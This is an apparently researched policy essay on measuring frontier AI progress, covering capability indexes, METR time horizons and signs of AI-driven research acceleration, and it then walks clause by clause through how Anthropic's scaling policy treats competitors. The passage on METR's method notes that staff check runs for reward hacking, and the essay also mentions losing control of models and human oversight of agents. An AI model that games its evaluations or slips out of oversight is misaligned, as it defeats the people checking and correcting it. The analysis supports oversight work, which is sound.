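The testing company Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of a model's scores on a set of tests that the company runs itself. The company chooses the weights, whereas the ECI's come from a statistical fit. The average requires results from every test in the set, but the ECI can place a model that hasn't been run on most of its tests. An advantage of the average is that testing a new model doesn't change other models' scores. But when tests are no longer useful and the company replaces them, the new averages can't be compared with the old ones.

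The tests also differ. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs AA-Omniscience, which measures how often a model makes up an answer when it doesn't know the correct one, and AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks. Neither is among the ECI's 59 benchmarks.

In September 2026, the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index ranked GPT-6 Astra differently. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a record ECI score of 166 for Astra, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* gives Artificial Analysis scores of 61 for Astra and 66 for Fable 5.1, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra performed about as well as Sol on that index. Astra would therefore have counted as an advance on the frontier under a promise tied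 to the ECI, but not under one tied to the Artificial Analysis index.

By November both indexes had the same leader. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and two days later Bogaart and colleagues reported its ECI score as 174, ahead of the previous record of 169. Artificial Analysis also ranked it first that month, with a score of 65. MindStudio, a software vendor's blog, gives Fable 5.1's score in September as 66, one point higher. Fable 5.2 is unlikely to be the weaker model, so either Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between or MindStudio got the figure wrong.

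### Detecting a sudden acceleration

An index that covers several years can also show whether the frontier is moving faster than before, which would be an early sign of AI speeding up its own development. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how soon an index would show an acceleration. Their simulated models improved steadily until a certain date and then two, four or eight times as fast, while benchmarks became harder at a constant rate. They generated benchmark scores from these models and estimated the capabilities from the scores alone. Then they fitted two straight lines to the frontier, let the method choose where the lines met, and declared an acceleration if the later line was steep enough.

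The method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months when the scores were moderately noisy and every model sped up. Noise made the biggest difference. When it rose from half to four times the baseline, detection took about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, larger accelerations were hardly any easier to detect.

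The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the method caught every one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be genuine. Ho and colleagues recommend it only for flagging accelerations that deserve a closer look, which seems right, because a law that stopped training at every alarm would mostly stop it for no reason.

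When they applied the method to real models, they found a break in April 2024, after which the frontier rose 1.95 times as fast as before, just short of the doubling they were looking for. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in the same month, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

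### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic has adapted the ECI for its own use. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* traces the adapted version, the AECI, to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the testing and safety report released with the model in April 2026. The card shows the scores only in a chart, so readers had to estimate them by measuring the positions of the dots.

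According to an independent page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, the AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, as Model Z's do in the example above. Anthropic's scores are therefore not directly comparable with Epoch's, even though the numbers look alike.

The AECI and the ECI give similar scores for some older models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists several of the scores that Kaplan published in December, including 142.5 for OpenAI's o1 and 149 for o3. Epoch's score for o1 is almost the same, at 142.7, but its score for o3 is 147.1, with a 90% interval that ends at 148.5, below Kaplan's score. The two scales may be further apart for the newest models, which Anthropic can test on private benchmarks that Epoch doesn't have. If a promise compared Anthropic's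 new model on the AECI with a rival's model on the ECI, the error could easily be larger than the lead being measured.

Kaplan's December post shows the AECI trend next to the loss trend. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the score rose by about 10 points, or about 15 points a year. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's unreleased model from November 2026 scores well above Fable 5.2.

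Estimates of how much Anthropic has sped up depend on when the change is assumed to have started. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes two estimates that Anthropic made when it introduced Mythos Preview. If the change started at Claude Opus 4.5, the AECI's rate of increase went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast. If it started at Opus 4.6, the rate went from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times as fast. The larger figure depends on a jump of about eight points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which is too short a period to establish a reliable trend.

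Outsiders can't recalculate the AECI because they don't have the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) charts the index, and METR had unusual access to the company for that work. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

The public ECI offers a partial check. Responding to METR's report, nostalgebraist (2026) notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 is visible in Epoch's data without any internal scores. The same data show no speed-up for Anthropic in 2024. OpenAI drove the industry's acceleration that year and held the lead for a while afterwards, and Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor about a year later. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same one-off gain from training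 models to reason, at different times. Whatever the cause, tracking only the top score can miss a speed-up, because a company that is behind can double its pace for months before the top score changes.

### Using the index as a trigger

Whether a promise has been kept shouldn't depend on when someone checks, but ECI scores change over time. Epoch AI warns that a model's score can change when results are added for other models and benchmarks, because all the data are fitted together, and that it may also revisit the two fixed points. The index now includes 59 benchmarks, up from 41 in an earlier Epoch AI overview. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 in September to 169 by November. The new statistical method probably explains only part of this rise, since it changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

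A three-point revision is large enough to change whether a model counts as advancing the frontier. Suppose a rival had released a model in October with a score of 168 that was never revised. The model would have been two points above the frontier by September's figures, but one point below it by November's. The rival could have delayed the release unnecessarily to keep its promise. If the revision had gone the other way, a company could break its promise months after a release without doing anything further.

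Small technical decisions also matter. The logistic curve never quite reaches 100%, so Epoch replaces a perfect score with 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) objects to this in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The exact replacement can affect the result because, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, an expected score of 99% corresponds to a model 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% corresponds to a model 69 points above it. Ho and colleagues mention that the division into benchmarks is also arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

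Even if no score ever moved, the lead might be smaller than the error. Epoch's data on the first reasoning models to set records illustrate this:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Gain on the previous model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 | +6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 | +2.0 |
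| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 | +2.4 |

o1 clearly advanced the frontier. The intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1 overlap, as do those for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so those two records are less certain. Such close results are common. Ho and colleagues found in late 2025 that the ten best models were all within about 0.2 units of each other on the paper's original scale, or four to five months of progress.

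Training for the test is a familiar weakness of benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do it more. A company that wants to avoid triggering its own promise has no reason to inflate its score. But it could benefit if a rival set an inflated record, because its own models could then improve further without passing that record.

### A frozen version and a stated margin

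The simplest way to stop scores from moving is to freeze the index. A promise could specify a dated version of the ECI, with its list of benchmarks, their difficulties and slopes, and the scores of existing models. Only each new model's capability would then need estimating, and later results couldn't change it. Epoch already does something close to this for its scores in particular fields. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, it generally keeps the difficulties and slopes from the main index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities.

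A frozen version would be useful only for a short time. The frontier advances 14 points a year, so it crosses the 13-point range where ARC-AGI is most useful in about 11 months, and WeirdML's 35-point range in two and a half years. The parties could agree to replace the version every year and to score the leading models on both the old and new versions to link the two scales. They would also have to agree that a verdict under the old version stands. This is cumbersome, but no harder than updating the basket of goods used to measure inflation, as statistical offices do.

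A promise should state a margin for small leads, and Epoch's new method allows that margin to be expressed as a probability. If the promise required at least a 90% probability that a model is ahead, GPT-6 Astra would count as ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 but not of Claude Opus 5.5. If the error in the difference between two models' scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, a lead of 1.2 points would give a probability of 72%, and a lead of 2.6 points would give 90%. At the recent pace, 2.6 points is a little over two months of progress.

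However, requiring a high probability would let a company avoid the trigger by publishing few results for its new model, which would keep the uncertainty wide. Reversing the burden of proof would remove that incentive, because the wait would apply unless the developer showed, with 90% probability, that its model was not ahead of the best existing one. Companies would then sometimes wait after releasing a model that turned out to be slightly behind. That seems acceptable for a 14-day wait, because the rule would reward thorough testing. A company facing Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would have a stronger case for a narrower rule.

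## The case for task length and research speed

A capability index rises with improvement of any kind, so GPT-6 Astra could set a record on the ECI without leading in software engineering. Anthropic's 14-day wait has the narrower purpose of slowing recursive self-improvement. Kaplan writes that companies must not let this process run without human oversight, given how uncertain they are about alignment. Anyone who shares that worry has a reason to tie a promise to skill at AI research, the ability behind recursive self-improvement.

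Anthropic reasons similarly in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It is concerned about automated research in any field where fast progress could upset the global balance of power, such as energy or weapons. For now it tests only AI research, because it expects current models to be relatively strong in that field and finds progress there easier to assess. Faster AI research could also bring on the policy's other dangers very quickly.

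Evaluators can look for this ability in a model's performance on test tasks, or for its effects on how fast a company's models improve.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's measure of task length comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR explains how it calculates this figure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

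METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If three people finish in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the task counts as 4 hours long. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or the times of people who were checking that the task worked.

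Next, METR connects a model to suitable tools, adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Software scores the results, and staff look for reward hacking, where a model gets a good score without really doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, much as Epoch does for the ECI. One way to write the curve is:

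chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(β × log₂(t / h)))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance is 50%. Suppose a model gets these results:

| Human time for the task | Share of runs that succeed |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% |
| 1 hour | 73% |
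| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 27% |
| 64 hours | 12% |

A curve with β = 0.5 passes through all five points and crosses 50% at 4 hours, which is the model's time horizon. The curve crosses 80% at about 35 minutes, so someone who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time can rely on it only for much shorter tasks.

On this curve, a new model with twice the horizon would succeed in 62% of runs on the 4-hour tasks, and the old one in 50%. On 20 such tasks, the new model would complete about 12 and the old one 10, a difference that could easily be luck. The full fit is more reliable because it uses tasks of every length, but it still needs many tasks near the horizon.

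A time horizon of 4 hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR finds that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR compares its tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do without knowing the project, and nearly all of them have a clear result that software can check, so a 4-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do half of a professional's job. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

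Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress then sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Her median forecast in January 2026 was that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of 24 hours.

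### Too few long tasks

The method is least reliable for the strongest models, which define the frontier. METR needs failures as well as successes to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and the best models fail at few of its tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it acknowledged that the latest models could already do most of the new set too. It said it was working to raise the level of ability the tasks can measure.

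For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is more than 12 times the bottom, or over three and a half doublings. Cotra explains that the task set contains far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the times humans need for the long ones are more often guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

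Timing two people on each of 50 new 40-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours of skilled work, about two years for one person, even if nobody gave up or failed. The tasks also might not stay useful for long. If the horizon doubles every four months, it rises eightfold in a year, so models that can do half of the tasks would soon be followed by models that can do nearly all of them.

Measurement is slow even with a good set of tasks. METR says that evaluating one model typically takes at least one to two weeks, because runs crash, tasks need repairs and people have to review suspicious results. If Anthropic asked METR whether a new model had advanced the frontier, the answer might arrive when the 14-day wait was nearly over. The wait would therefore have to start automatically, but it could end early if the model turned out to be behind the frontier.

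METR also doesn't measure every strong model, and it asks readers not to treat its list as a complete record. A version of its page updated through May 2026 listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published horizon. So a company could beat the highest horizon on the chart without beating the best model in use.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR responded to the shortage of long tasks on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update covers public models, so it can show where the public frontier is but not the internal one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones.

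*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. In January, Cotra gave 40 hours, or one working week, as the 80th percentile of her forecast for the end of 2026.

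But the models did badly on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did badly on them.

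A promise based on task length would not count a model as an advance if it had much better judgement but could only do checkable tasks of the same length as before. Yet that model might do more to let AI research continue without people than one that could do tasks twice as long with no better judgement, which would count. A promise aimed at recursive self-improvement would therefore need a test of judgement too. Such tests are hard to repeat for every new model, because experts have to grade the work and may disagree.

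Kinniment and colleagues report both the time horizon and a composite measure called the MCI, which has its own statistical model. They conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. They also include robustness checks and diagnostics for the time horizon. In October, Fithian (2026) had recommended in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that readers interpret horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as METR and others add longer tasks.

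Fithian's analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI models shows that doubling a task's length adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. For AI models, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The range where difficulty hardly rises is well below today's frontier, so it matters little for a promise made now. But a similar range among week-long tasks would be hard to detect because there are so few of them, and a small improvement there could look like several doublings of the horizon.

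An outside check of METR's earlier results suggests that the time horizon is more reliable for measuring the rate of progress than the level of capability. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3, which is more than four months of progress at the recent pace.

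That is a serious problem for a limit set at a fixed number of hours, but a smaller one for a frontier-relative promise. If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the same model still leads. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one bias that would also affect the trend. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows.

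Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a different objection, that test tasks exaggerate what models can do in real research. He compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with METR horizons estimated from ECI scores. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. These estimates are extrapolations, not horizons that METR measured, but METR itself warns that its tasks are much tidier than ordinary work. A constant gap would not affect which model was ahead, but Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that part of each advance on the tests does not carry over to research.

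### Double the rate of progress

Measuring how fast models improve avoids relying on test tasks that don't resemble research. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold of this kind for automated AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation.

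Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. The baseline is either the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest pace it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much, whichever is faster. Automation, and not just more staff or chips, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to speed up further.

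Anthropic illustrates a doubling of the rate of progress with an example. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective, so effective compute grows 3 × 3, or 9-fold. At twice the rate, two years of progress happen in one. Because each year's growth multiplies the last, effective compute grows 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold. Anthropic stresses that doubling researchers' productivity is different, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

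The speed-up in researchers' work would probably have to be much larger, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In Anthropic's example, if compute still grows threefold, better algorithms have to provide the remaining 27-fold improvement, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Researchers find better algorithms through their own work and through experiments that use compute. If both matter equally, as in a simple economic model Cotra uses, and the compute for experiments doesn't increase, the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of the speed-up in work. Progressing three times as fast then takes nine times as much work.

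Cotra's own range for this step is four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She calls the figure very uncertain but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. That report is weak support for her estimate, because people are not very good at judging how much a tool helps them. If she is even roughly right, the threshold gives a late warning, since AI could make researchers several times as productive well before overall progress doubled. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

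In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Cotra, who did not work on that assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

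The policy allows this because it applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling. An observed doubling would have been hard to establish anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's confidence interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, with the doubling threshold near the middle. Anthropic's system cards put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more for Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 times for Haiku. Including the latest internal models raises the figure to about 1.9. A company that insisted on certainty could truthfully have said that it hadn't yet observed a doubling.

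Counting expected acceleration lets precautions start before a dangerous speed-up is complete. But it makes it harder for outsiders to check the decision, which then depends partly on the company's forecasts for models nobody else has seen. The cause of the acceleration is also open to dispute. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic got a one-off gain from training models to reason, which would explain some of the acceleration without automation. The finding could still stand, since the policy only requires it to be plausible that automation played a substantial role.

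The threshold compares Anthropic with its own past, so it doesn't locate the frontier. A company in second place could cross it by catching up quickly, while a leader could advance the frontier every few months at a steady pace and never cross it. The threshold therefore can't replace the trigger for Anthropic's 14-day wait, but it could determine how long the wait should be. If the rate of progress doubles, two weeks bring as much progress as four weeks did before, so a fixed wait gives safety researchers less time relative to what they have to examine. Under the policy, meeting the threshold calls for stronger security, logging and review, but not a pause.

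### Anthropic's measures of its own research

On 17 September 2026, days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It proposes that frontier companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee AI agents and intervene in their actions, and how the companies divide their computing power. Anthropic included a snapshot of its own figures and said it would expect them to change if companies coordinated to slow down.

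Of these measures, the share of research that AI performs comes closest to measuring recursive self-improvement directly. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic is concerned about AI shifting from collaborating with people to leading, by making decisions such as which direction research should take. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

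A promise could use this share as a trigger, for example by requiring a company to wait once AI makes half of its main research decisions. But the share would depend heavily on what counts as research. A model might write almost all of the code for an experiment that a person had chosen, designed and interpreted. AI would then have done nearly all of the research as measured by lines of code, but very little as measured by decisions. METR's tests of judgement suggest that people still add the most by making those decisions.

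Oversight is more useful for deciding when a company may continue than for deciding when it must stop. Agents now assign dozens of tasks to other agents, so a company can lose track of what its systems are doing even if no single model has improved much. A rule could let research resume only after people show they can follow and interrupt this work. That would fit Pachocki's proposal to link each common limit to progress in monitoring.

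Anthropic considers compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, and Lifland and colleagues would need the same figures to enforce their limits on how companies use their chips. If a company moved much of its compute from serving customers to training and experiments, that would be an early sign of faster progress, before the company had a new model to test. The figures don't measure how well a company uses its compute, though, so a large improvement in algorithms could speed up research without changing how the compute is divided.

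Anthropic explained its methods in detail so that other companies could use them, and comparisons will mean little unless companies adopt the same definitions. Anthropic also plans to have embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor the figures.

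## The case for fixed danger thresholds

A company can test its own model for dangerous abilities without knowing what its rivals have trained. People who favour fixed thresholds would base safety promises on these tests, regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked largely this way from September 2023 until February 2026, when the company decided it could not commit to some safeguards unless its rivals adopted them too.

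A typical threshold, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic compared what such people could do with the model, given funding and up to a year, with what they could do using the online resources of 2023. Fixing the year keeps rivals' newer models out of the baseline. If Anthropic had used whatever tools were available on the day of the test, every new release by any company would have raised the baseline, and a very dangerous model might not have crossed the threshold.

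If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. Anthropic therefore didn't need proof that a model was dangerous before strengthening its safeguards.

A company can keep its models below a fixed threshold and still make its rivals hurry. Worry about this effect is a reason for promises to stay behind the frontier, like the informal one some people believe Anthropic made.

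### How one careless company could lower everyone's standards

When promises depend on what rivals do, one company with weak safeguards can lead the others to weaken theirs. Suppose three companies each promise to block 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, but allow themselves to match any rival that releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards. A fourth company, which has promised nothing, then releases a comparable model that blocks only 60%. Attackers can now use that model, so each of the three reasons that its own stricter safeguards prevent little harm, and lowers them to 60% without breaking its promise. If the fourth company later improves to 99%, none of the three has to follow, because each can point to the other two, which still block only 60%.

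Developers call this reasoning marginal risk analysis, which means estimating how much a company's model adds to the danger that other companies' models already create. The argument is fairly persuasive for misuse, because an attacker needs only one weakly protected model, but much less persuasive for loss of control, where each company's model is a separate hazard. Suppose a careless company has a 3% chance each year of losing control of a model, a careful company has a 1% chance, and the two risks are independent. The chance that at least one loses control is about 4%. If the careful company relaxes to the careless company's standard, the chance rises to about 6%.

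In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation SaferAI found that several leading developers measure risk relative to competitors in some way. They warn that when one company lowers its standards, it also lowers the baseline for every company that measures itself against it. They scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34%.

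In the versions they assessed, the companies bring in their rivals in different ways:

| Company | Comparison with rivals | What happens when a rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A marginal risk clause lets it judge its safeguards against competitors' practices | Weaker safeguards can count as adequate |
| Google DeepMind | It assesses dangerous abilities relative to "widely available" models, and can cite marginal risk when deciding to deploy | It can justify a release that adds little to the existing risk |
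| Meta | Its threshold covers only models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | A model with the same ability as a rival's may not cross the threshold |

Google DeepMind added its marginal risk provision in version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025. Meta's wording may have the largest effect, because its threshold might never apply to a Meta model in second place, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have to decide to rely on a comparison with competitors. Even Anthropic's older policy included a comparison. Its standard for protecting a released model, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, concerned help that greatly increased an attacker's ability to do harm "relative to other available tools".

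These clauses are evidence of what companies allow themselves to do, which may differ from what they do. A company can also weaken a fixed threshold regardless of what rivals do. Google DeepMind's earlier framework described a dangerous acceleration of AI research as, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates, which is much harder to check.

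OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself shows that thresholds can be worded more precisely. It is met when a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. But eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for setting measurable danger thresholds.

### Anthropic's argument against pausing alone

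In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic argued that a company that stops regardless of what its rivals do could make the world less safe. It reasoned that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others kept training and releasing models without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. The company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

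In a passage that Stelling and colleagues cite, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly warns that static thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. In November 2026, Amodei said that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

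The strength of this argument depends on the length of the pause. A company that is three months ahead can pause for two and still lead, but if it paused for a year it would probably fall behind the frontier. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause on general release. Anthropic did not wait for its rivals before pausing, so it evidently thinks it can accept some delay. A long pause in training would be a much larger sacrifice.

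The argument is also weak because any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use it, and most probably do. If the three leading developers all reason this way, none will pause, even if all three would prefer that everyone did. Anthropic recognises this as a collective action problem. It would like third parties to oversee all the relevant developers, probably through national regulation, and to decide whether each has made an adequate case for safety.

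### From the 2023 pause commitment to version 3.0

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, paired levels of ability with sets of safeguards that it called AI Safety Levels. If a model reached a new level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic would first look for temporary measures that gave the same protection. If it found none, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

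The policy had an exception for rivals' behaviour from the start, and Anthropic later widened it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, traces its history. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the risk. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

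On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, which describes its highest security level as currently impossible and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

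Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. On its own, Anthropic commits to keeping the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it activated in May 2025. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to protect model weights from most state-backed thieves.

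Williams and Freund point out that this reverses Anthropic's starting position. Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if others fell short. It now promises weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

### Appendix A, clause by clause

Anthropic moved its remaining promises about rivals to an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the three scenarios that version 3.0 introduced. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), published on 12 November, reports that the newest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was the August risk report, so version 3.4 was apparently still current.

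The first clause applies when Anthropic is in the lead, meaning that it has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment until it has one. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, which includes the "double the rate of progress" test. The lead therefore depends on who has reached a fixed threshold or soon will, rather than on a margin on a benchmark or index.

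The clause does not define "soon", and the definition could determine whether the clause applies when the leading companies are only a few months apart. Anthropic could hardly ever have clear evidence that it was alone if "soon" means within six months, but it sometimes might if "soon" means within six weeks. The duty to delay is also easier to end than to trigger, because Anthropic needs clear evidence to conclude that it leads, but the duty ends once it no longer believes that its lead is significant.

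The second clause applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have a highly capable frontier model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall level of protection, as far as it can judge, and delay until it does. Because the condition covers all such competitors, a single careless company can release Anthropic from this promise, much as in the example of the four companies. Anthropic doesn't list its competitors or limit them to one country, so a secret government project would presumably count if it were close enough to having such a model, and Anthropic might never learn about it.

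The remaining clause works in the opposite direction. If Anthropic has strong evidence that any competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. One careful competitor is enough to raise the standard, even if neither company has a highly capable model. But Anthropic doesn't promise to delay anything in the meantime, and the cost condition excludes the most expensive safeguards.

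Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model. Whether it has promised to delay depends on its rivals and on what it knows about them:

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Clause on leading | Clause on rivals' safety |
|---|---|---|
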